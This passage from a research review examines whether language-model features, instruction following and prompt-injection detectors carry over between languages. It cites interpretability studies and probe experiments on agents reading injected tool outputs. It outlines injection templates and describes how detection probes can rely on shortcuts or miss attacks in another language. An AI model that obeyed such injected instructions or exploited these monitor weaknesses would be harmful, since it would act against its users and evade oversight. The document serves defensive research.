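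This is compatible with shared grammar features. A model that represents the meaning of a sentence identically in every language still needs features that track which language it is writing, and removing these would harm one language in particular. The figure of 540 also doesn't show that everything else is shared, because the definition excludes any feature active on fewer than a tenth of tokens. A feature for a specific concept in Korean would rarely meet that threshold.

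The activation of a language feature on a word also depends on the surrounding text. When Deng and colleagues placed Korean and French nouns at the end of Spanish sentences, the Spanish context raised the activation of Spanish features on those nouns and lowered the activation of Korean or French features. A Chinese instruction on an English web page might therefore activate language features somewhat differently from the same instruction on a Chinese page, though a whole sentence gives the model more evidence of its language than a single noun does.

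Changing the alphabet has a larger effect. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote text from languages such as Hindi in Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the romanized and original versions typically shared less than 30% of their combined features. The romanized text shared almost no features with English. The separation persisted in larger models that understood the romanized text better. Shuffling the word order changed the features much less than romanizing the text did.

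Verma and colleagues conclude that models organise their representations around surface form rather than a single common language. But they selected features associated with particular languages, so it remains unclear whether a feature for a plural noun or a command also changes with the script.

### Swapping values between languages

Bogdanov and Huang tested interchangeability more directly. They gave five models 250 grade-school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The models wrote step-by-step solutions in each language, and for each model they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then trained SAEs, with 128 active features per activation, on a range of layers in each model where the languages looked most alike.

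To swap values from a Chinese solution into a German one, they followed these steps:

1. Take an activation from each solution to the same problem, at the same layer and the same number of tokens before the end of the reasoning.
2. Encode both with the SAE and list the features that are active in both. Call this set S.
3. In the German features, replace the values in S with the Chinese values and leave everything else unchanged.
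4. Rebuild the activation and add back the German reconstruction error.
5. Continue the German run from the altered activation and compare the model's prediction at the end of the reasoning with its original prediction.

They measured the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities p and the new ones q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The result is zero if nothing changes. If a model originally gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the swap makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping more features naturally tends to disturb the output more, so they divided by the number swapped:

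KL per shared feature = (KL_cross − KL_same) / |S|

All three quantities are averages. KL_same comes from a control in which the donor and recipient are in the same language. If the example above involved 50 shared features, the score would be about 0.007. Lower scores mean the features are more interchangeable.

They repeated the test with a second SAE at each layer, which was also trained to produce similar features for solutions to the same problem in different languages. The table shows how often this aligned SAE had a lower KL per shared feature than the standard one.

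| Model | Problems solved in all six languages | Features shared, standard SAE | Layers where the aligned SAE did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |

Overlap differed widely between models of similar size. In both Qwen models it grew with depth, from 11–15% at the earlier layers tested to 50–62% at the last. In Llama it stayed between 4% and 6% throughout.

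Swapping feature values was no safer at layers where languages shared more features. At layer 15 of Gemma, languages shared 96.5% of their active features, the highest share for any standard SAE. Swapping the values there changed the model's most likely next token in 63.3% of cases, also the highest rate. Part of the reason is that this swap altered over 120 features, compared with about seven in Llama. But dividing by the number of features doesn't show a benefit from overlap either. The average KL per shared feature was 0.0124 at layers with under 15% overlap, 0.0080 at those with 15–60%, and 0.0138 at those with more.

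Training the SAE to align the languages didn't solve this. It raised geometric similarity at nearly every layer of every model. This measures whether problems with similar features in one language also have similar features in another. Swaps became less disruptive in Qwen, where the score at the last layer of the smaller model fell from 0.0085 to 0.0021, but more disruptive in Gemma, where the average score rose from 0.014 to 0.032. The language models were the same in both conditions and only the SAE differed, so measured overlap depends partly on which SAE researchers use.

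### Why the same active features can behave differently

In an overlap count, a feature is shared if its value is above zero in both languages, even if the two values are very different, like the 4 and 0.4 in the simplified refusal example. Later layers may also combine a shared feature with language-specific ones, so the same value can have different effects in each language.

Some features overlap between languages because they are active on almost every input. At Gemma's layer 21, about 90% of features overlapped even between different maths problems. Swapping in values from a different problem disturbed the output slightly less than swapping in values from the same problem in another language (0.0081 against 0.0088 per feature), so the high overlap at this layer is weak evidence of shared reasoning. At most layers, values from the same problem were less disruptive. This was true in 25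 of 28 comparisons with values from another problem or values shuffled among the shared features.

Bogdanov and Huang also examined what activates the most consistently shared features. Many were active on the full stop or colon around the final answer, and one was active on the verb that introduces the answer, such as German "ist" or Spanish "es". Others were active at the start of a reasoning step. These similarities between languages relate more to how a solution is laid out than to the calculation.

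A disruptive swap doesn't prove that features are language-specific, either, because two activations that both lie 50 tokens before the end can belong to different steps of the solution. The same-language control doesn't correct for this, because it replays the same solution and so changes nothing. Swapping between two different English solutions to one problem would show how much disruption comes from differences in wording and order.

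The swap results are also uncertain because the SAEs were trained on rescaled activations, but the main experiment gave them activations at their original scale. When Bogdanov and Huang reran the swaps with rescaling at a few layers, both Qwen results held, but three of the four Llama and Phi results reversed. The rerun produced no valid swaps at the one Gemma layer they tried, so the Gemma result has not been confirmed with rescaling.

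Replacing a whole activation in Gemma worked better than swapping only the shared features. *Language Defaults Before Content* tested the base version of Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language and mostly wrongly in another. Copying the last-token activation at layer 17 from the successful run into the failing one raised accuracy to 0.71. An activation from a different question gave 0.26, about chance for four options, so the answer carried over between languages. One likely reason this worked better is that a whole activation keeps its features consistent with one another, whereas swapping only the shared ones mixes two languages. The test was also easier, since the activation only had to convey a letter from A to D.

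Bogdanov and Huang tested a single kind of task on models of up to 4 billion parameters, with only one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Their findings are also limited to problems that a model solves in all six languages. This selection makes the solutions comparable but excludes every case in which the model fails in one of the languages. A study of refusal with the same design would leave out harmful requests that a model refuses in English but answers in Yoruba.

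## Instruction following: what carries over from training, and what has been found inside

The first evidence that instruction following carries over between languages came from training rather than from looking inside a model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using example responses and human ratings, and called the result InstructGPT. Almost all the instructions in the training data were in English, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the model, reports that it could also follow instructions in other languages. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, while InstructGPT began the story. The researchers picked this prompt by hand and didn't measure how often such requests worked. InstructGPT also often answered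 instructions in other languages in English.

English examples changed what the model did with French text, although they fit the rule "follow instructions if they are in English" just as well as the rule "follow instructions". It is debatable whether this needs explaining. GPT-3 had learned French before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the broader rule is simpler, so the only real question may be how a model learns to translate. But knowing French explains only why InstructGPT was able to write the story, since GPT-3 also knew French and didn't carry out the request.

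One explanation is that training mostly adjusts middle-layer features shared by every language, which would naturally produce the broad rule. Another is that the model learned from ordinary text how to answer questions in each language separately, and the English examples only made it favour answers over other kinds of text. The languages would then need to share little more than that preference. Observing the model's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

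### Training in one language, testing in others

Later studies measured how much carries over. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, translated 4,640 English instructions and responses into 11 other languages. They trained 12 copies of Google's PaLM 2-S, each on one language, and gave every copy 617 test instructions in all 12 languages. A larger model compared each copy's responses with those of the copy trained on the test language. A copy scores 50 if its responses were rated equally good, and 0 if it lost every comparison.

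Every copy of PaLM 2 learned to follow instructions in languages other than the one it was trained on. The copies trained on English, Italian and Spanish did best on average. Even the weakest, trained on Hindi, scored over 30 in 9 of the 11 other languages. Transfer therefore doesn't depend on English examples, though PaLM 2 may still rely on English internally.

Replacing just 40 of the English examples with examples in other languages raised scores considerably, including in six languages absent from the training set. Splitting the same number of examples among three or four languages brought the average score in unseen languages close to 50. One possible reason is that even a few examples in other languages contradict the narrow rule. Neither the similarity between two languages nor the amount of pretraining text in a language significantly predicted transfer.

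PaLM 2 learned from many languages in pretraining, so Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tested Llama-2, which learned mostly from English. They trained its 13-billion-parameter version on 15,000 English examples and had people rate its responses from 0 to 2. Helpfulness averaged 1.77 in English and 1.35 across French, Portuguese and Russian. Much of the difference came from factual errors, which have more to do with knowledge than with following instructions. When they added constraints such as "answer briefly", the model met 62% of them in English and 65% in Russian. But it did much worse in Russian on some, such as formatting the answer as a web page (14%, against 57% in English).

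Transfer also depended on how the model was trained. With only 1,000 English examples, helpfulness fell to 0.94 in the other languages but stayed at 1.60 in English. The model often answered in the wrong language or wrote incoherent text. Training with a step size ten times the best setting also made it mix languages. A model can therefore learn something close to the narrow rule. Unlike Shaham and colleagues, Chirkova and Nikoulina found that adding translated training examples didn't make responses more helpful, though the model answered in the right language more often.

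Other experiments change only the language of the text that the instruction refers to. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained models on English hate-speech tasks and found improvements in other languages, but kept the test instructions in English. This shows that a model can apply an English instruction to text in another language, but the experiment didn't test whether the model would obey an instruction written in that language, which is what matters for an agent reading a Chinese web page.

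*Getting More from Less* tested whether transfer requires example answers. The researchers trained Mistral-7B only to translate product reviews into English, then asked it whether reviews in 20 languages were positive or negative. Training on 10,000 Chinese reviews raised accuracy from 58.0% to 75.8% in Swahili and from 63.2% to 84.0% in Icelandic. Training on Swahili reviews instead raised accuracy in Swahili to 81.2% but lowered it from 83.0% to 51.4% in Thai and from 71.0% to 54.0% in Bengali, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy in English also rose, from 89.2% to about 95%, so some of the gains may come from practice with reviews rather than from closer links between languages.

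These results suggest that pretraining provides most of what transfers. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for encoder-only models, which read text but don't generate it.

### Features and directions for instructions

In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to search for the features responsible for following instructions. They tested instructions to translate a sentence, summarise it or include a keyword, and wrote each instruction three ways in English and once each in Chinese, German and Japanese. They needed several wordings because a direction derived from only one barely worked for other wordings of the same instruction. The sentences to be translated or summarised came from a dataset in 15 languages.

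For each instruction, they compared 800 pairs of prompts with and without it and gave every feature j a score:

C_j = (number of pairs in which j is active only with the instruction) / 800

They then removed the instruction and added the directions of the highest-scoring features to the activation, each at its average strength. For translation into French, adding one feature never worked, and adding five had almost no effect. Fifteen worked best, and 30 did worse. With 15 features, the model fully followed the missing instruction about 25% of the time. A looser measure gave about 70%, but it also counted responses that only mentioned the instruction's keywords, such as a garbled English sentence containing "French translation".

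*SAIF* provides some evidence of overlap, because the features had to respond to a mixed set of wordings. But a feature active only for the three English wordings could still score 0.5 if all six wordings were equally common. The steering results show that the features have a causal effect when the text to be processed is in different languages. Because He and colleagues pooled the languages before choosing the features, we can't tell whether features found with English instructions would work for Chinese ones.

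Steering also worked best at the last layer. At the layer before it, the looser score fell from 0.64 to 0.33, and steering failed at earlier layers. The second-ranked feature at the last layer promotes words such as "French" and "Paris". Features this close to the output may help the model produce French without representing the instruction to translate. Languages share the most features in the middle layers, so the last layer is an unlikely place to find a common representation of instructions.

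In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used whole activations instead of separate features. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. As with the refusal direction, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations, here at the last token, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the instruction's direction, u.

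To steer a new request with activation x', they added c·u, choosing c so that the projection onto u matched its average when the instruction is present:

c = z̄ − x'·u

If that average z̄ is 5 and the new activation projects to 2, for instance, they add 3u.

Without any written instruction, the four models met format requirements about 10% of the time by accident. Steering raised this to about 30%, so the directions have a causal effect. However, the test requests came from IFEval, an English benchmark. Some instructions asked for an answer in Urdu, Hindi or German, but they were themselves written in English. The Urdu direction's top words included "Pakistan" and "Islam", so it seems to carry associations with the language as well as the command to use it.

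### Task vectors that work in several languages

The best evidence across languages comes from models that infer a task from examples instead of reading an instruction. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task. To find these heads, researchers give the model a prompt with several worked examples, then a corrupted version with the answers shuffled. They replace one head's output on the corrupted prompt with its average on intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The function vector is the sum of the best heads' average outputs:

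v = Σ_{(ℓ,j)∈A} ā_ℓj

A is the set of chosen heads, and ā_ℓj is the average output of head j in layer ℓ. Adding v to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, used examples in five languages to extract vectors for labelling the emotions in a sentence. They added each vector to Qwen3-8B while it labelled sentences in every language. The table gives macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all emotions equally and has a maximum of 100.

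| Language of the sentences | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vectors from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 50.5–54.4 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 41.3–44.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.3–44.2 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 60.3–62.4 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 70.7–72.4 |

Xue and colleagues added vectors to prompts without examples. A vector from another language worked nearly as well as one from the same language, and sometimes better. This effect is causal, and it suggests the vectors are close to interchangeable across languages. A strict test of interchangeability would instead replace the task representation already present in a prompt.

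The vectors also point in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 between languages. Some of this similarity may arise because they all combine the same heads, which the researchers had chosen using a separate task. Comparing vectors for unrelated tasks would show how much. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the range of possible answers, and the set of emotions is the same in every language, so part of the effect may be a push towards emotion words. In a harder version of the test, the prompt also offered irrelevant labels such as colours. Qwen3-8B labelled one sentence expressing fear "yellow" without the vector and "fear" with it.

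In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from examples of English words translated into French, German or Spanish. Each vector moved correct translations up the model's ranking in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "password", the words that rose most in Gemma-2-2B's ranking included Italian, French, Spanish and Russian ones. The vectors seem to represent "translate" without specifying the target language.

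Depending on the model, between 6 and 8 of the top 10 heads were the same for every language pair. Removing the vector's direction made translations rank lower in several languages but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one or two points. However, Laiyk and colleagues tested only single English words in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Also, a translation that rises in the ranking may still be far from the top.

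*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that a steering vector trained for one language worked better in languages with similar representations. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that adding the average difference between target-language and English activations helped models apply worked examples across 19 languages, although some task transfers failed. A task direction may therefore be shared across languages but work best after correcting for the language in use.

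A model may use something other than function vectors when it reads an instruction. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified another kind of task representation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the heads that carry it are largely different from the function-vector heads. Results for one kind of representation may therefore not apply to another.

None of these studies takes an instruction-following feature from instructions in one language and tests whether it causes the model to follow instructions in another. The closest result is Anthropic's experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "synonym" features from an English prompt changed the task in French and Chinese, but those prompts were sentences to complete, not instructions. Researchers could test this directly by deriving the JSON direction from Chinese instructions and removing it while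 the model reads an English request for JSON. If the model then stopped producing JSON but still answered the question, the direction would have a causal role in both languages.

### How large the gaps are, and what might cause them

*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared instruction following in 23 languages, using the same 795 questions in each. Every question came with one to three instructions, such as a word limit or a phrase to repeat. It checked some responses with fixed rules and others with a language model, and gave partial credit for partial compliance. The table shows average scores for high-, medium- and low-resource languages.

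| Model | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% | 82.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1% | 76.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.9% | 72.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.2% | 58.7% | 31.5% |

GPT-4o's low score in Quechua (39.5%) accounts for part of its gap. Without Quechua, its low-resource average would be 75.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68.2% in Quechua, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the language. GPT-4o scored higher in Swedish (89.6%) and Filipino (87.8%) than in English (86.2%). All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current gaps may be quite different.

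A model may score low because it misinterprets the instruction, or because it interprets the instruction correctly but fails to carry it out, for instance by miscounting words in Telugu. It may also interpret the words correctly without activating the feature that makes it treat them as an instruction to follow.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a second test, in which they wrote the whole prompt in English and asked for the answer in the target language. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rose from 31.5% to 52.7% in low-resource languages but barely changed in high-resource languages (68.0% to 68.6%). The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by more than half when the model no longer had to read the low-resource language. *LuxInstruct* (2025) similarly found that examples with instructions in other languages led to better answers in Luxembourgish than examples entirely in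 Luxembourgish.

The remaining gap of about 16 points suggests that execution matters too, since the model still had to write in the low-resource language. Differences between types of instruction also suggest this, since models usually managed style and tone in every language but had more trouble with exact repetition and with punctuation, especially in non-Latin scripts such as Telugu.

Switching to English would help whether the model misunderstood the instruction or lacked the feature for following it, so it can't distinguish between the two. Asking the model to restate the instruction in English would be more informative. If it restates a Telugu word limit correctly but ignores it, researchers could add the word-limit direction from English at its usual strength. If the model then follows the limit better, that would suggest the feature was missing or too weak in Telugu. If it doesn't,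 the model may be unable to count Telugu words, or the English direction may not work in Telugu.

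## Probes that detect prompt injection, and whether they work in a second language

An instruction is an injection because of who wrote it, so a feature that only marks text as an instruction can't detect one. Dong and colleagues looked inside AI agents for a signal that the agent has just read an injected instruction. They also tested their detector on a Chinese version of their English data. That test is the most direct evidence available on whether the two languages share such a signal.

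### A probe for exposure

The data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four applications: online banking, Slack, travel booking, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. An agent carries out a user's task by calling tools, and some of the data it retrieves contains an attacker's request. AgentDojo has six templates for these requests. The simplest puts "TODO:" in front of the request, and a longer one presents it as an important message from the user. Combining the applications and templates with four system prompts gave 92 settings, because one template doesn't work in the workspace. For most models, the researchers planned over 61,000 runs.

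Each example is a moment when the agent is about to act, labeled positive if the latest tool result contains injected text, whether or not the agent goes on to obey it. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on these exposure labels reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 on new settings, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed reached 0.825 to 0.891.

Dong and colleagues trained linear probes to detect prompt injection in eight open-weight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes, one per layer, read the residual stream just after the marker that opens the agent's turn, before the agent has written anything. The team trained them on eight settings and tested them on 16 others with new applications, attack templates and system prompts. At the best layer, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, whereas random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59.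 The probes needed little training data. A probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.909 with 256 examples, and one for the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 reached 0.944 after training on a single setting.

The best layer varied widely between models, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2 and later layers in some others. The researchers chose it by its score on the test settings, so the headline figures are slightly inflated.

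### From English to Chinese

For the cross-lingual test, Dong and colleagues translated the user's messages and the tool content into Chinese but kept the structure of the tasks, tools and injections. They ran Qwen3-8B on the Chinese version and trained new probes. The table gives AUROC on the 16 unseen settings.

| Training language | Layer | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
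| English | 25 | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 25 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 34 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

A probe trained on the other language scored slightly lower than one trained on the test language, by 0.036 in Chinese and 0.022 in English. A probe trained on both languages matched each single-language probe on its own language, so a single direction can detect injection in both. The experiment didn't test whether the direction has a causal effect.

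The results by layer are harder to interpret. Layer 25 had the best average transfer, and layers 23 to 26 worked well in both directions. But the English probe did best on Chinese at layer 2 and was less stable in the middle layers. Transfer from Chinese to English was better than the reverse in 31 of the model's 36 layers, with the largest gaps around layers 16 to 21. Features for grammar and for opposites overlap most across languages in the middle layers, so a probe that detected a similarly abstract concept of injection should transfer well there. By layer 2, a model has done little processing of a Chinese sentence, so the early peak suggests that something simpler than meaning also transfers.

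Qwen3-8B also sometimes called different tools in Chinese than in English, so injections appeared at different times in the two test sets. Among 23,654 matched pairs of moments, 2,797 (about 12%) had an injection in one language but not the other. Each label is correct for its own run, but the AUROCs reflect these differences in behaviour as well as the change of language.

English and Chinese are also a favourable pair for testing transfer. Qwen3-8B comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and these are probably the two languages it handles best. Good transfer between them is only weak evidence that a probe would also work in Yoruba or Bengali.

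### What else the probe could be reading

The high AUROCs are weaker evidence than they seem, even in English. As the first section described, Kale and Vishwanath scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the same kind of test with seven numbers that use no information from the model. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three measure the length of the whole prompt, the most recent tool result, and all tool results so far. The position numbers alone scored 0.80 to 0.86.

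This works because the negative examples are other moments from attacked runs, before the injection appears or after the agent has continued to later steps. AgentDojo's injections appear at predictable points and usually make the tool output longer, so a classifier can learn when injections tend to appear without learning what an injection is.

Dong and colleagues argue that a larger training set makes their probe less reliant on shortcuts. As the set grows, the gap between the probe's scores on training data and on unseen settings narrows, which suggests less reliance on quirks of the training data. But this doesn't rule out shortcuts that also work in the unseen settings, such as position and length. Kale and Vishwanath still got 0.91 to 0.96 from their seven numbers in applications their classifier had never seen.

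To see what probes respond to, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with several variants at the same point in the same task. A "clean twin" has no injection, and a "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also tried a harmless instruction to a human reader, and the attacker's request as plain text. They then trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes as matched negatives, adding plain-text attacks as positives. The table shows the percentage of cases flagged at the default threshold, as a median across six models.

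| Case | Should be flagged? | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched negatives, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched negatives, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | no | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alike | no | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction | no | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Plain-text attack | yes | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The standard probes detect part of the injection. In familiar applications, they ranked attacks above their clean counterparts with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven numbers. Using matched negatives raised the probes' median to 0.98. In new applications, however, the improved probe missed many more plain-text attacks at the default threshold.

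The Chinese data keeps the structure that makes these shortcuts possible. A step number means the same thing in both languages, and an injection lengthens a tool output in both, although Chinese text takes a different number of tokens. A classifier that used only the seven numbers would therefore probably transfer well from English to Chinese. This is an inference from how the datasets were built, and neither team tested it. If it is right, the shortcuts could account for part of the 0.940 on Chinese.

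In another experiment, Dong and colleagues put a two-option question at the start of a model's reasoning and measured the probability of each answer. They did this for 128 statements about the situation and ranked them by how well the answers tracked the probe's score and predicted exposure. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", while "Prompt-injection risk is present" came fourth. This is consistent with the false alarms on harmless instructions. English and Chinese may share a feature for instruction-like text in a tool output, which is useful to a detector but broader than injection.

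### A control in both languages

Matched negatives in English and Chinese would separate these explanations. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Record the agent's tool calls for each task once and replay them in both languages, so that every pair of moments has the same history. Kale and Vishwanath used a similar replay to check their English pairs.
2. At each moment, prepare the attack, its clean twin, a look-alike, a harmless instruction and a plain-text attack in each language.
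3. Train a probe on the English cases only.
4. Measure how well it ranks Chinese attacks above their own Chinese twins, and how many harmless Chinese cases it flags.
5. Repeat this with the seven numbers in place of the activations.

If the English probe ranked Chinese attacks above their twins almost as well as it ranked English attacks above theirs, position and most other features of the conversation couldn't explain the transfer. If its AUROC fell to the level of the seven numbers, most of the apparent transfer would come from those features. Another version of the test could put Chinese injections into English tool outputs, and English injections into Chinese ones, to check that the probe isn't just reacting to a change of language.

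Real web pages often mix languages in this way. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 38,675 attacked web pages, each paired with a clean copy. Most of the injections come from live websites. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the page around it, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. The dataset records the languages of both the injection and the page, so it contains much of the material needed for a test that pairs attacked pages with clean versions.

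Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train small detectors that read the page itself rather than a model's activations. If f(x⁺) is the detector's score for the attacked page and f(x⁻) its score for the clean copy, the training loss for a pair is

L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ·softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

The first part of the loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for misclassifying either page. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores higher than its clean copy by about a margin m. Since the two pages differ only in the injection, the detector can't lower this penalty by learning the page's topic or layout. The same loss would work for a probe trained on pairs in two languages.

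The collection may underrepresent injections in rarer languages. The pages came from an automatic classifier and a set of text patterns, and a page was kept only if at least four of six votes from three large models identified an injection. An injection in a language those models handle poorly would be less likely to be included.

### When the threshold or the direction fails

A deployed detector needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Suppose a probe's scores in English average −2 for clean moments and 2 for injected ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0 catches about 98% of the injections and flags 2% of the clean moments. If every score in Chinese is 2 higher, the AUROC is still 0.998, but the same threshold flags half of the clean moments. If every score is 2 lower, the threshold misses half of the injections.

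AUROC can't reveal this kind of failure, and Dong and colleagues report only AUROCs for their cross-lingual tests. Kale and Vishwanath observed the failure between applications. They trained a text classifier with matched negatives and set its threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. It caught 38% of successful attacks in new applications when the threshold came from the training applications, and 87% when it came from the new applications' own traffic. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of attacks, so an operator could do the same with ordinary Chinese traffic. But the adjustment doesn't always help. It reduced the share of successful attacks that their probe caught in new applications from 82% to 74%.

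Research on hallucination, where a model states something false, provides a broader test across languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on the activations of four Llama and Mistral models to predict whether an answer was wrong (*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*). The table shows the average AUROC for questions about capitals.

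| Language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Right and wrong answers are about equally separable in all four languages, but the English detector's AUROC was close to chance in Urdu. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because AUROC doesn't depend on it. The English detector must be combining the activations in a way that doesn't work for Urdu.

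To explain the drop, Datta and colleagues imagine a case in which wrong answers average −5 and right answers 5 in English, while in Urdu wrong answers average 10 and right answers −10. Right and wrong answers are perfectly separable within each language, yet the English threshold gets almost every Urdu answer wrong. Because the classes have swapped sides, rather than only the threshold shifting, the English detector would also rank the Urdu answers backwards, with an AUROC near 0.

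Training on all five languages almost closed the gap, as joint training did for exposure in English and Chinese. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested whether hallucination signals transfer between English and Arabic in six models and found transfer feasible in models such as Phi4-mini and Ministral. In these models, right and wrong answers were partly separable within each language, and the English and Arabic features overlapped substantially. Qwen3-8B may meet both conditions for injections in English and Chinese, but other models and languages may not.

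### Detectors that read only the text

Text classifiers help to show what a detector can achieve from wording alone, but not whether a model's features are shared. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) built detectors for indirect injections in English and Bangla (Bengali), with machine-translated attacks. They trained their main detector, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, on both languages, so it doesn't test transfer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.894 overall, with a gap of 0.068 between the languages. Adding a classifier based on short strings of characters raised the score to 0.921 and reduced the gap to 0.052.

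A small gap between languages can be misleading. DeBERTa-v3-large, another model in the comparison, had an F1 of 0.833 and a gap of only 0.002, but it flagged essentially every example and its AUROC was 0.52. Its gap was small because it was useless in both languages. The classifier based on character strings reached an AUROC of 0.84, so a detector can identify many of the synthetic attacks from their wording alone.

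Muhtadi and Tazwar also used the combined detector to protect seven models by adding a warning to the prompt whenever it flagged a document. The average attack success rate fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. The gap between the languages was larger in Qwen3.5-9B, where the rate fell by 30 percentage points in English and 12 in Bangla. They suggest that some Bangla attacks evade the detector. The warning might also have less effect on the model when it processes Bangla.

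Translating everything into one language before classification avoids the problem of transfer. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) does this for English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, and reports detection rates above 96% and false-positive rates below 2.1%. But its tests mostly concern jailbreaks, which still contain the harmful request after translation. An injected instruction such as "Forward these emails" is wrong only because of its source, and translating the sentence doesn't show where it came from.

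### Where the model places the source of a text

A different kind of probe measures how a model represents the source of a text. In chat models, tags mark each stretch of text with its role, such as user or tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. They trained a linear probe to predict the role from the activation at each token. Because the same passages appear in every role, the probe can only learn the effect of the tags. A token's "Userness" is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role.

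In real conversations, the probes' output depended more on the style of the text than on its tags. Even inside tool tags, user messages kept a Userness (the probability assigned to the user role) of 76% to 88% in four models, while the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. A model can therefore represent a command on a web page much as it represents a request from its user.

Userness also predicts whether attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues put one command, to upload a secret file, into 212 templates, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role the template claimed. This is strong evidence of a link, although a template might raise Userness and compliance separately.

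The training data for these probes holds the text fixed and changes only its source, which the experiments with translated words did not do. A bilingual version would train the role probe on English passages and apply it to Chinese ones in the same tags. If it still identified the roles, authority would be readable across languages. Because style matters, it is hard to guess how the probe would score a foreign-language injection. A Chinese command could resemble a user's request in its phrasing, but differ from one in its language if the actual user has been writing in English.

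### Presence and success leave different traces

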